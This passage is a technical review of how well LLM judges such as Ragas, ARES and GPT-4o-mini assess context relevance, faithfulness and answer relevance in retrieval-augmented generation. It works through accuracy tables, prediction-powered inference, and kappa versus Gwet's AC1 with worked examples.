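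The Romanian evaluation also scored context relevance as the ratio of extracted sentences to all sentences, so that formula doesn't rule out high agreement with people. Its prompt was stricter and limited extraction to the "essential sentences" needed to answer the question, which is closer to the original definition than to the original prompt. Because the model was also much stronger and the language was different, the Romanian figures can't show which change mattered most. They do suggest that the 0.70 from 2023 isn't a lasting limit on how well a language model can judge context relevance.

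## The ARES tests: asking for a yes or no instead of a proportion

A judge can assess a context by answering yes or no to whether a passage is relevant, without counting sentences. In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) built such judges for RAG systems and compared them with Ragas on six datasets. Ragas labelled passages correctly 23% of the time, while a yes-or-no prompt to the same family of model was correct 75% of the time. This comparison separates the effect of the scoring formula from that of the model better than the 50 Wikipedia questions could, because the formula changes while the model stays roughly the same.

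### How ARES trains its judges

ARES trains three small classifiers on invented questions about the developer's own documents, then corrects their average verdicts with human labels. The developer must supply the documents, at least five example questions with answers, and roughly 150 or more human-labelled items.

FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, first reads passages from the documents and writes a question and an answer for each. ARES keeps a question only if a search for it returns the original passage as the top result, which removes vague questions.

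These questions, passages and answers serve as positive examples, but a classifier also needs negative ones. ARES creates weak negatives by pairing a question with a random passage, so the question about the library's Saturday hours might get a passage about swimming pool fees. For strong negatives, which are harder to spot, ARES takes another passage from the same document, such as a paragraph about the library's history, or a similar passage from elsewhere if the document has only one. A weak negative answer is one that belongs to another passage, and a strong one is written by FLAN-T5 to contradict the right answer. ARES uses equal numbers of weak and strong negatives.

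ARES then trains three copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a model with only 304 million parameters. One gives a yes or no on context relevance, one on faithfulness and one on answer relevance. A system's score on each is the share of yes verdicts, which ARES adjusts using prediction-powered inference, a statistical method covered below.

### Nine mock systems, six datasets

To know the right scores in advance, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built mock RAG systems. They took correct passages and answers from existing datasets and mixed in wrong ones, either from the same Wikipedia article or from a random one. The nine systems had success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 percentage points, with an average of 80%. They did not test faithfulness this way because the datasets contain no human-labelled unfaithful answers.

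The datasets vary widely. Natural Questions contains Google searches, HotpotQA contains questions that require several passages to answer, Wizard of Wikipedia contains chat conversations, and FEVER contains claims to check. MultiRC has reading comprehension questions on texts from school science to fiction, and ReCoRD has news statements with a missing name.

ARES was tested against GPT-3.5 Turbo and Ragas 0.0.18, which also used GPT-3.5 as its judge. The GPT-3.5 Turbo prompt included eight worked examples and in most cases asked whether the document was "sufficient" for answering the question. Ragas 0.0.18 probably still used the ratio of extracted sentences to all sentences, since Es and colleagues' release notes first list a different formula, based on the order of the passages, in version 0.0.19.

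The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Context: Ragas | Context: GPT-3.5 | Context: ARES | Answer: Ragas | Answer: GPT-3.5 | Answer: ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 31.4 | 73.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| HotpotQA | 17.2 | 75.3 | 92.3 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 81.3 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 36.4 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 96.1 |
| FEVER | 23.7 | 60.4 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 78.5 |
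| MultiRC | 16.1 | 72.4 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 82.7 |
| ReCoRD | 15.0 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 92.3 |
| Average | 23.3 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 88.0 |

On average, Ragas and the prompted judge did equally well on answer relevance, but they were 51 points apart on context relevance. Both used GPT-3.5, so a general inability to recognise relevant text can't explain the gap. The prompted judge was about as accurate on contexts as on answers, and ARES was more accurate on contexts in three of the six datasets. Context relevance looked much harder only with Ragas, which scores it as a proportion.

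The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a yes or no, because the prompted judge also had worked examples and a differently worded question. More importantly, the two methods define relevance differently. If one sentence in a five-sentence passage answers the question, the Ragas formula gives 0.20, as intended, but the ARES test counts the passage as relevant. Some of Ragas's apparent errors therefore come from this difference in definition.

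The prompted judge's accuracy of 75% is lower than the 80% a judge would get by always saying yes, since 80% of the passages are relevant. The prompted judge could still be useful, because a judge that gets three quarters of the relevant passages and three quarters of the irrelevant ones right has an accuracy of 75% and a kappa of 0.39. But a judge that says yes at random 92% of the time also reaches 75%, with a kappa of zero. Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't give separate accuracies for relevant and irrelevant passages, so we can't tell which of these two judges the prompted judge is more like.

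### Accurate rankings from inaccurate labels

Ragas did much better when the task was to put the nine systems in order. These are the averages over the six datasets:

| Method | Context: accuracy | Context: tau | Answer: accuracy | Answer: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 23% | 0.87 | 74% | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 75% | 0.82 | 73% | 0.90 |
| ARES | 83% | 0.92 | 88% | 0.92 |

On context relevance, Kendall's tau for Ragas ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, meaning it ranked between one and five of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Ragas was far less accurate on contexts than on answers, but its tau was somewhat higher on contexts. Its average tau for contexts even exceeded that of the prompted judge, even though the prompted judge used 300 human labels to correct its scores.

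A low ratio can still be informative if it is lower for irrelevant passages. Suppose relevant passages get an average ratio of 0.30 and irrelevant ones 0.05. A system that retrieves a share p of relevant passages then has an average score of

0.30p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.25p

The score is 0.225 for the system with a 70% success rate and 0.275 for the one with 90%. Both scores are far too low to serve as estimates of the success rate, but they rank the systems correctly. They would do so whatever the average ratios for relevant and irrelevant passages, as long as the average for relevant passages is higher. But if every passage with a ratio below 0.5 is labeled irrelevant, most of the relevant passages are misclassified and accuracy drops sharply.

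The ranking needs many questions because neighbouring systems in this example differ by only 0.006. Roychowdhury and colleagues measured a standard deviation close to 0.20 on telecom documents. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and 2,000 questions per system, chance would reverse one or two pairs of systems on average, giving a tau of about 0.92, near the better Ragas results.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not explain how they turned the Ragas ratio into a yes or no, in either the paper or the software's description on PyPI (*ARES*). The choice matters because, in the example above, a cut-off of 0.15 would probably label far more passages correctly than one of 0.5, even with the same judge and extracted sentences.

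A simple cut-off doesn't fit all of the results. A judge that rejected every passage would be right 20% of the time if accuracy covers all nine systems equally, and Ragas scored below 20% on three datasets. With a cut-off, Ragas could score that low only by accepting irrelevant passages at more than four times the rate of relevant ones, and a ranking based on those verdicts would come out backwards. Yet on HotpotQA, one of the three, tau was 0.94. The ranking presumably used the raw ratios, while the accuracy may have counted Ragas as correct only when the ratio was exactly 1 for a relevant passage or exactly 0 for an irrelevant one. Under that rule, Ragas would be wrong on a relevant passage whenever the judge left out a single sentence. This is a guess, but a rule like this seems more likely than a judge that accepts irrelevant passages more often than relevant ones.

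The 23% therefore shows that the ratio is a bad substitute for a yes-or-no label, at least with the conversion used here. It doesn't show that GPT-3.5 extracted the wrong sentences, or that the ratio contains no information about relevance. Ragas has since added a context relevance score that doesn't use a proportion. According to Ragas' *nvidia metrics*, the judge gives a grade of 0, 1 or 2 in response to each of two separate prompts.

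### Real systems and the limits of the labels

The mock systems were an easy test in some respects. One printed example of an irrelevant context pairs a question about a film on Pushkin's death with a passage about Einstein's visit to New York. Wrong passages from the right article are harder to judge, but some may also answer the question. Nobody checked for this, since Saad-Falcon and colleagues based the labels on how they assembled the data and did not have annotators read each pair.

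The passages are also mostly short, and the judge has to tell a right passage from a wrong one. WikiEval instead compared a good context with the same context plus padding. A yes-or-no judge that correctly called both WikiEval contexts relevant would produce only ties. So the ARES results can't show how well a yes-or-no prompt would detect superfluous text, which the strict Ragas definition penalizes.

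The main pattern also appeared with ten real systems, which combined different search programs and answering models and retrieved one passage per question. On three of the datasets, average accuracy for context relevance was 34% for Ragas, 74% for the prompted judge and 80% for ARES. For answer relevance, average accuracy was 75%, 76% and 88%. Tau for context relevance was 0.76 for both Ragas and the prompted judge and 0.91 for ARES. However, only the search program should affect context relevance, and the ten systems used just four search programs, so this is a weaker test of ranking than the number of systems suggests.

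Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, on answers that people had labelled for an earlier benchmark. ARES was right on 62.5% of 707 chat answers and 84.0% of 510 answers about news articles. Always saying yes would have been right on 85.9% of the news answers. Faithfulness was clearly not easy for ARES to judge, although the different datasets make a direct comparison with the other two qualities unreliable. The estimated share of faithful answers was still within 2.5 points of the truth in both cases, because wrong yeses and wrong noes can largely cancel out in an average and because ARES also corrected the estimate with 200 human labels.

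The judges in these tests all date from 2023 or earlier, so their accuracies are out of date as estimates of what a language model can do. But the contrast between the two ways of using GPT-3.5 doesn't depend on GPT-3.5 being a strong model.

### Correcting an average with human labels

A developer who wants to know what share of contexts is relevant can let a judge label thousands of them, but the judge's errors may bias the result. Human labels don't have that bias, but there are rarely enough of them for a precise estimate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. In the version for a simple average, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give as their introductory case, one measures the judge's bias on the labelled items and subtracts it:

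θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ)

The first term is the average of the judge's verdicts f on N unlabelled items X̃, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The second is the average difference between the judge's verdict and the human label Y on n labelled items X.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 5,000 unlabelled contexts. On another 200 contexts, which people have labelled too, it passes 78% and the people pass 70%. The judge is 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is

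0.80 − (0.78 − 0.70) = 0.72

The estimate is a little higher than the 70% from the human labels alone because the judge passed a slightly higher proportion of the large set than of the small one. This suggests that the 200 labelled contexts were somewhat worse than average.

PPI corrects the average and leaves the single verdicts as they are, so it doesn't help a developer find out which contexts are bad. The 95% confidence interval is

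θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²(f−Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. With 5,000 unlabelled items the second term is tiny, so the precision depends almost entirely on how often the judge and the people disagree about the 200 labelled ones. If they agree on 90%, the interval in the example is ±4.4 points, compared with ±6.4 for the human labels alone. If they agree on only 76%, it is ±6.8, and the developer would have done better to ignore the judge. The break-even point is at about 79%.

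Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this with a weight λ for the judge. In the example, the estimate becomes

0.70 + λ(0.80 − 0.78)

The estimate is 0.72, as before, when λ = 1, and 0.70, the human figure, when λ = 0. The method chooses λ from the data, so a poor judge has little influence and, in practice, almost never makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone.

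How much a judge helps depends on its correlation r with the human labels. With the best weight and a very large unlabelled set, each human label is worth about 1/(1 − r²) labels used without the judge. 200 labels are therefore worth about 267 at a correlation of 0.5, and about 556 at 0.8. When the judge and the people pass the same share of items, r equals Cohen's kappa, so kappa is a better guide than accuracy to a judge's usefulness here.

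When ARES applied PPI with 300 human labels, the average tau of its classifiers for context relevance rose from 0.88 to 0.92, though it isn't obvious why. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this as 78% fewer labels than the 1,350 needed to label 150 items for each of nine systems, so all nine systems seem to have shared the same 300. Subtracting the same bias from all nine scores would not change their order, so some other detail of the procedure must have produced the gain.

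Sharing labels between systems also breaks PPI's assumption that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of relevant contexts and 30% of irrelevant ones. It would accept 72% of contexts from a system where 70% are relevant, and 84% from one where 90% are relevant. If 80% of the shared labelled contexts are relevant, it would accept 78% of them, so the correction adds 2 points to both systems' scores. The corrected scores are 74% and 86%, a gap of 12 points instead of the true 20.

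*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for this problem. It treats the judge's verdicts as noisy labels, uses a small labelled set to estimate how often the judge accepts good items and how often it accepts bad ones, and builds both rates into a statistical test. In the example, where those rates are 90% and 30%, the correction gives the true shares exactly: (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.70 and (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.90. This works across systems only if the judge's error rates are the same for each system.

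### When a judge's labels add information

In practice, using a judge may help very little. Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, applied PPI to a RAG system that an investment fund uses to examine companies before buying them. Their judge was GPT-4o, and people labelled a sample of the answers on finance, IT and personnel. An answer counted as relevant only if it contained nothing off topic.

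The judge rated far too many answers as relevant. On IT questions, people rated 32% of the answers fully relevant, and the judge rated about twice as many that way. Agreement on answer relevance was 50% to 69%, with a kappa between −0.05 and 0.18. Adding hundreds of judge labels to 29 or 30 human labels per topic was equivalent to having 29 to 32 human labels alone. The judge did a little better on faithfulness, with a kappa of 0.26 to 0.36, and adding its labels to about 140 human labels per topic was equivalent to having 142 to 162.

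Martinon and colleagues also simulated better judges. With 140 human labels and a starting uncertainty of 7 points, a judge would have to agree with people on 93% of items to reduce the uncertainty to 4 points. They note that writing a prompt good enough for this can take longer than another round of human labelling.

A study from 2026 measured the errors of ARES-style prompts directly. In work on how failures spread through a RAG system, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, gave GPT-4o-mini close copies of the ARES prompts and had it judge retrieved passages and answers for HotpotQA questions. They compared its verdicts with reference labels from the dataset:

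| What the judge assessed | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | True success rate | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77% | 17–19% | 15–22% | 26–31% |
| Answers | 88–94% | 32–43% | 30–33% | 52–57% |

The true rates for answers come from the paper's main results. The calibration table lists 21% for all three answering models, but that figure doesn't fit the other columns.

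False acceptances distort a judge's estimate more when good items are rare. With one of the three search methods, 21% of the retrievals were successful and the judge wrongly accepted 19% of the rest. It therefore overestimated the success rate, and nearly half of the retrievals it accepted were failures. On an ARES mock system with 80% relevant passages, a judge with the same error rates would underestimate the share of relevant passages at 65%, because it would reject many good passages and have few bad ones to accept. Its accuracy would be about 80% for the search method and 78% for the mock system, so the change in the direction of the bias can't be detected from accuracy.

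Some of the false acceptances are probably defensible. Retrieval counted as successful only if it returned both paragraphs that the dataset lists for a question, and in about half the cases it returned just one. Models that attempted an answer with one paragraph were right 31% to 50% of the time, so one paragraph may sometimes have been enough. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference word for word, whereas the judge had to decide whether the answer was relevant and drew correct information from the documents. An answer with an extra "the" or a fuller name would not match the reference but would still meet the judge's criteria.

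Von Däniken and colleagues then used a statistical model that accounts for the judge's error rates to test whether adding its labels to 200 items with reference labels improved the estimated share of correct answers. With 5,000 judge labels, the 95% interval narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.5 points, and the average error hardly changed. Because the width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, roughly 35 more reference labels would have narrowed it as much. The PPI rule of thumb predicts a similarly small gain, since the error rates imply a correlation of about 0.42 between the judge and the reference.

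They also looked at which labels are most useful when people can't label everything. They wanted to estimate how often the answering model behaves properly, meaning it answers correctly when the search succeeds and declines to answer when the search fails. For two answering models, labelling only the retrieval gave 66% and 58% of the information that labelling both retrieval and answer would give. Labelling only the answer gave 29% and 41%. If the model answers after a failed search, for example, its behaviour is wrong whatever the answer, so the retrieval label is enough to judge it. For this purpose, labelling time is better spent on the contexts than on the answers.

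## A 2026 comparison on three documents: the agreement measure decides which quality looks hardest

Rehman and colleagues wrote ragR, a package for building and evaluating RAG systems in the programming language R, and tested whether its scores matched human judgement. Two people read every item, whereas most of the labels in the ARES tests came from the way the researchers had assembled the data. Context was the hardest quality to judge by one measure of agreement and among the easiest by another.

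### Ninety questions and four kinds of label

The three source documents were an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The researchers wrote 30 questions and reference answers for each document. For every question, the system retrieved five chunks of up to 1,600 characters, and GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer from them. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

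The judge and the annotators labelled the same items, but the items differed from one quality to the next:

| Quality | What gets a label | Possible labels | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Each retrieved chunk | Useful or not | 450 |
| Context recall | Each statement in the reference answer | Supported by the context or not | 130 |
| Faithfulness | Each statement in the generated answer | Supported by the context or not | 383 |
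| Answer relevance | Each generated answer | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 90 |

Both annotators followed the same written protocol and relied only on the text provided. Neither could see the other's labels or the judge's. The judge had already split the answers into statements, so the annotators could disagree with its verdicts but not with how it had divided the answers.

Rehman and colleagues used only questions that had an answer in their source document, because the Ragas scores handle refusals badly. "I don't know" gets a zero for answer relevance and contains no statement to check for faithfulness. As a result, nearly all the answers were good, which strongly affects the agreement figures.

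### Context precision is not the 2023 ratio

Context precision measures how high the useful chunks come in the search results. If v is 1 for a useful chunk and 0 for any other, and Pₖ is the share of useful chunks among the first k, then

CP = (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_K P_K) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K)

Suppose the council's system retrieves five chunks about the library, and the first and third are useful. Then P₁ = 1 and P₃ = 2/3, so CP = (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If only the first is useful, CP = 1, even though the other four are irrelevant. Ragas' *Context Precision* gives an example with a question about the Eiffel Tower and two chunks, one about the tower and one about the Brandenburg Gate. The score is 1 when the Eiffel Tower chunk comes first and 0.5 when it comes second.

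Unlike context precision, the 2023 ratio falls with every irrelevant sentence, regardless of the order of the text. A padded WikiEval context could still get full marks for context precision if the padding came last. The ragR results therefore can't confirm or refute the 0.70 that Es and colleagues reported, although both concern the quality of the context.

Context recall measures whether the context is missing anything, as the share of statements in the reference answer that the context supports. It needs a reference answer, which the original Ragas scores were designed not to require. A judge can misjudge support by relying on what it already knows. In the example in Ragas' *Context Recall*, which also uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reference answer states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only retrieved sentence states that Paris is the capital of France. The retrieved sentence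 doesn't mention the tower, but the printed score is 1.0.

### The agreement figures

Rehman and colleagues report raw agreement (the same as accuracy), Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1. Kappa and AC1 both correct for chance agreement, but in different ways. For answer relevance, they used versions of kappa and AC1 that give half credit when two ratings are one step apart. The judge's agreement figures are averages over the two annotators.

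| Quality | Document | Annotators: raw | Annotators: κ | Annotators: AC1 | Judge: raw | Judge: κ | Judge: AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Anatomy | 0.967 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.837 | 0.664 | 0.686 |
| | Policy brief | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.955 | 0.807 | 0.594 | 0.640 |
| | Alice | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.877 | 0.724 | 0.777 |
| Context recall | Anatomy | 0.984 | 0.880 | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.350 | 0.938 |
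| | Policy brief | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.827 | 0.986 |
| | Alice | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.966 | 0.817 | −0.029 | 0.780 |
| Faithfulness | Anatomy | 0.954 | 0.604 | 0.948 | 0.901 | 0.257 | 0.885 |
| | Policy brief | 0.954 | 0.615 | 0.948 | 0.931 | −0.010 | 0.926 |
| | Alice | 0.961 | 0.749 | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.303 | 0.887 |
| Answer relevance | Anatomy | 1.000 | undefined | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.946 |
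| | Policy brief | 1.000 | undefined | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| | Alice | 0.967 | 0.792 | 0.982 | 0.817 | −0.066 | 0.854 |

Context precision is the hardest quality for the judge in all three experiments when agreement is measured by AC1, though on *Alice* its score is only 0.003 lower than that of context recall. Faithfulness looks far worse than context precision when measured by kappa, and answer relevance looks worse still. Context precision has the lowest raw agreement only on the anatomy textbook.

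The differences nearly vanish when one compares scores for whole questions instead of single labels. The judge's score for a question differed from the annotators' by 0.11 on average for context precision and faithfulness, 0.10 for answer relevance and 0.09 for context recall. Some wrong labels on chunks don't affect the score. For example, if the first chunk is useful and the judge wrongly accepts the second as well, context precision stays at 1.

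### Why kappa and AC1 disagree

Suppose an annotator and a judge each check 100 statements, and each calls 95 of them supported. They share only one of their five rejections:

| | Annotator: supported | Annotator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 91 | 4 |
| Judge: unsupported | 4 | 1 |

Raw agreement is 0.92. Two raters who each approved 95% of statements at random would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of them, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

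AC1 has the same form but a different correction:

AC1 = (Po − Pγ) / (1 − Pγ), with Pγ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of statements that a rater calls supported, averaged over the two raters. In the example, Pγ = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 = (0.92 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.91. If the labels had split evenly, both corrections would be 0.50, and a raw agreement of 0.92 would give 0.84 on either measure.

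The statistician Kilem Gwet derived this correction by assuming that raters are sure about most items and guess at random on the rest. Lopsided labels then suggest that there was little guessing, so AC1 subtracts little for chance agreement. This is a reasonable assumption for two careful people who have seen mostly good statements. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, argues for AC1 using psychiatric diagnoses. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases of one personality disorder, yet the lowest kappa was 0.565, where AC1 was 0.757. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 because relevant documents are usually rare, and kappa drops towards zero in groups where nearly all items have the same label.

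The assumption is much less reasonable for a judge that may approve things by habit. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that Pγ is actually the *disagreement* expected by chance. As a result, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, which is when high agreement means least. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative one. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, but AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

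The four judges in the next table check 100 statements, of which an annotator rejects five:

| What the judge does | Raw agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects one of the five and four others | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Rejects none of the five and five others | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Approves everything | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Rejects all five and five others | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Only the last judge is much use to someone looking for unsupported claims, but AC1 puts it slightly below the judge that approves everything.

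Kappa separates these judges well, but with so few rejections it can depend on one or two items. On the policy brief, the judge's kappa for context recall was 0.827. The figures imply that the judge matched one annotator on all 38 statements, and that one annotator rejected only one statement and the other only two. On *Alice*, one annotator rejected nothing, which makes kappa zero whatever the other rater does.

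This is not a reason to dismiss every low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares model judges with people on rule violations by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one common type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare types, and the paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity. Rarity explains why a few disagreements lower kappa so much, but a kappa at or below zero also means that the judge and the people picked out the same rare cases no more often than expected by chance, which matters if the judge is used to find them.

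### The unsupported statements that the judge missed

Rehman and colleagues don't report how many statements each annotator rejected for faithfulness, but only one set of whole numbers fits their rounded figures. For each document, the stricter annotator rejected every statement the other rejected and a few more.

| Document | Statements | Stricter annotator rejected | Both annotators rejected | Judge rejected | Judge and both annotators rejected |
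|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 131 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | 77 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 383 | 34 | 17 | 17 | 4 |

The judge rejected 4 of the 17 statements that both annotators considered unsupported. On the policy brief it rejected only one statement, which both annotators had accepted. On all three documents, a program that approved every statement would have agreed with the annotators more often than GPT-4o-mini did (0.94, 0.94 and 0.92, against 0.90, 0.93 and 0.90) and would have had a higher AC1. Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement on faithfulness as very strong, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

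Overall agreement consists mostly of easy approvals, which are of little use to someone who relies on a faithfulness check to learn which claims to distrust. If the council's system makes 100 claims about opening hours and fees, five of them unsupported, and the judge catches only one of the five, it approves the other four and they reach residents. A false alarm usually takes a developer a minute or two of reading to check.

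A better measure for this purpose is specific agreement, which counts only one label. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend it for medical tests because agreement on the common result otherwise hides what happens with the rare one. For unsupported statements it is

2 × statements both raters reject / (rejections by one rater + rejections by the other)

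In the worked example with one shared rejection, this gives 2 × 1/(5 + 5) = 0.20 for unsupported statements and 0.96 for supported ones. In the ragR data, agreement on unsupported statements is about 0.24 between judge and annotators, compared with 0.67 between annotators. Human readers can also agree much more on one category than the other. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports agreement of 0.97 when readers called a finding absent and 0.25 when they called it present.

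The judge did much better on chunks. Roughly three chunks in ten got the rarer label, which is why kappa and AC1 are close for context precision. That label was very probably "useful", because otherwise the search would have ordered the chunks from two of the documents almost at random. If so, specific agreement on useful chunks was about 0.78, and the judge accepted about nine in ten of the useful chunks and about one in five of the others. This false acceptance rate is close to the 17% to 19% that von Däniken and colleagues measured for the same model on HotpotQA passages. It is also consistent with the judge's context precision scores, which were higher than the annotators' on every document.

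GPT-4o-mini made more mistakes on chunks than on statements, but it was far better at telling good chunks from bad ones than supported statements from unsupported ones. It matched the annotators on 84% of chunks, while giving every chunk the more common label would have matched them on only about 69%.

Part of this advantage may come from using the majority of three calls as the judge's label for each chunk. GPT-4o-mini had also written the answers it was checking, which may have made it lenient about their claims. With only 17 unsupported statements, the 95% interval for the share that the judge catches runs from about 10% to 47%, so the larger TREC evaluations of support are a better test of whether faithfulness is hard to judge.

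### Answer relevance without a reference answer

ragR measures answer relevance with the Ragas score. The judge writes three questions from the answer, and the score is their average similarity to the real question.

The annotators rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, so Rehman and colleagues converted the similarity to the same scale. Scores below 0.25 became 0, scores above 0.75 became 1, and the rest became 0.5. They set these cut-offs in advance, at the midpoints between neighbouring ratings.

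The cut-offs would make sense if a similarity of 0.5 meant a half-relevant answer, but it may not. Roychowdhury and colleagues warn that thresholds for cosine similarity are hard to set and that some embedding models give even random sentences high similarity scores. The ragR rule would class their adapted embedding model's average of 0.55 as only partly relevant.

The annotators rated all 60 answers about the anatomy textbook and the policy brief fully relevant, while the judge marked down three of the textbook answers and six of the policy brief answers. For *Alice*, the published figures imply that the judge marked down four answers, one annotator marked down one and the other marked down two, with none in common. In all, the judge marked down 13 of the 90 answers, and neither annotator objected to any of those 13. The weighted AC1 is still between 0.85 and 0.95. The data don't show whether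 the judge could recognise an irrelevant answer, because the sample contained hardly any.

Other studies used answers of more varied quality. Oro, Granata and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, had three annotators rate answers from 1 to 5 on 50 questions about books, 50 about film scripts and 50 about Italian asset management documents. They compared these ratings with the answer relevance scores of Ragas and TruLens, and with a Ragas score for correctness that uses a reference answer. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge before the slash and GPT-4 Turbo after it:

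| Score | Books | Film scripts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas answer relevance | 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.23 |
| TruLens answer relevance | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 0.28 |
| Ragas answer correctness | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.05 / 0.53 |

With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with no relationship. The stronger judge model did no better on books and film scripts. The two models' Ragas relevance scores correlated at 0.63 on books and 0.74 on film scripts, so the procedure fairly consistently measures something other than what the annotators were rating.

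This is partly because the annotators' scale combined relevance with correctness, and they could see the reference answer. A direct but false answer, such as "4 p.m." for the library, should get a high relevance score and a low human rating. Relevance and correctness diverged widely in one of the telecom study's set-ups. Average answer relevance was 0.78 when the search had found the right section and 0.74 when it hadn't, while a score for factual correctness dropped from 0.77 to 0.24. A low correlation with overall quality therefore doesn't prove that a relevance score fails to measure relevance, but it does mean the score is a poor guide to whether users will be satisfied.

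A high correlation can also mislead. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared scores from four evaluation tools with two people's ratings of one system's answers to 96 French business questions. Faithfulness scores, which don't use a reference answer, correlated only weakly with the ratings. But a version of context recall reached a correlation of almost 0.7, although it is meant to measure the retrieved text, not the answer. Brabant suspects that this score partly reflects how easy each question was, and a study of one system can't rule that out.

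*RAGChecker* (2024) avoids that problem by comparing answers from different systems to the same question. People stated their preferences on 280 pairs of answers from eight systems. The correlation with their overall preference was 0.34 to 0.35 for TruLens answer relevance and 0.16 to 0.18 for the ARES version. A Ragas score that measures similarity to a reference answer had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.57. ARES had been right on 88% of answers in its own tests, but many of the irrelevant answers there belonged to a different passage. Two real systems answering the same question will usually both stay on topic, so people's preferences must depend mostly on other things.

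The most favourable results come from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics*, in which the software company Snowflake tested its own judges. Its answer relevance judge, which is prompted directly for a verdict, had moderate to substantial kappas on HotpotQA questions. These kappas are more informative than high raw agreement would be, because a judge that approved every answer would have a kappa of zero.

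## Other definitions of good context: share of relevant text, sufficiency and usefulness

The earlier experiments used different definitions of good context. In WikiEval, the better context was the one without superfluous text. In the ARES tests, a passage counted as good if it was the right one for the question, however much else it contained. If these are different qualities, some of the disagreement between judges and people may come from the definition rather than the model. Later researchers have defined good context as text with a high share of relevant sentences, text that is enough to answer the question, or text that helps the answering model succeed.

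### Two contexts for the library question

The resident still wants to know what time the Mill Street library closes on Saturday. Suppose one search program returns a page of council notices:

> The Mill Street library closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays. The swimming pool opens at 7 a.m. Garden waste goes out on alternate Tuesdays. Residents can renew parking permits online. The council meets on the first Monday of the month. Dogs must be on a lead in Victoria Park. The recycling centre doesn't take paint. Allotments cost £40 a year. The town hall lift is out of order. Bonfires need no permit.

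Another search program returns a leaflet:

> The Mill Street library lends books, films and board games. It is open six days a week. Saturday is its busiest day. Members can borrow up to twelve items. Loans last three weeks. A story hour for children begins at 10 a.m. on Saturdays. The reading room has forty seats. The library closes on public holidays. Staff can help with printing. The building went up in 1904 as a corn exchange.

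The notices and the leaflet each have ten sentences. One sentence in the notices answers the question of when the library closes, and the other nine are about other things. The leaflet is entirely about the library but doesn't give the closing time.

The Ragas ratio for the notices is 1/10, or 0.10. The leaflet's ratio depends on which part of the prompt the judge follows. A judge that returns "Insufficient Information" gives the leaflet 0. A judge that copies whatever might help could take the four sentences about Saturdays and opening days, for a score of 0.40, or all ten, for 1.00. The notices score higher than the leaflet only if the judge returns "Insufficient Information" for the leaflet.

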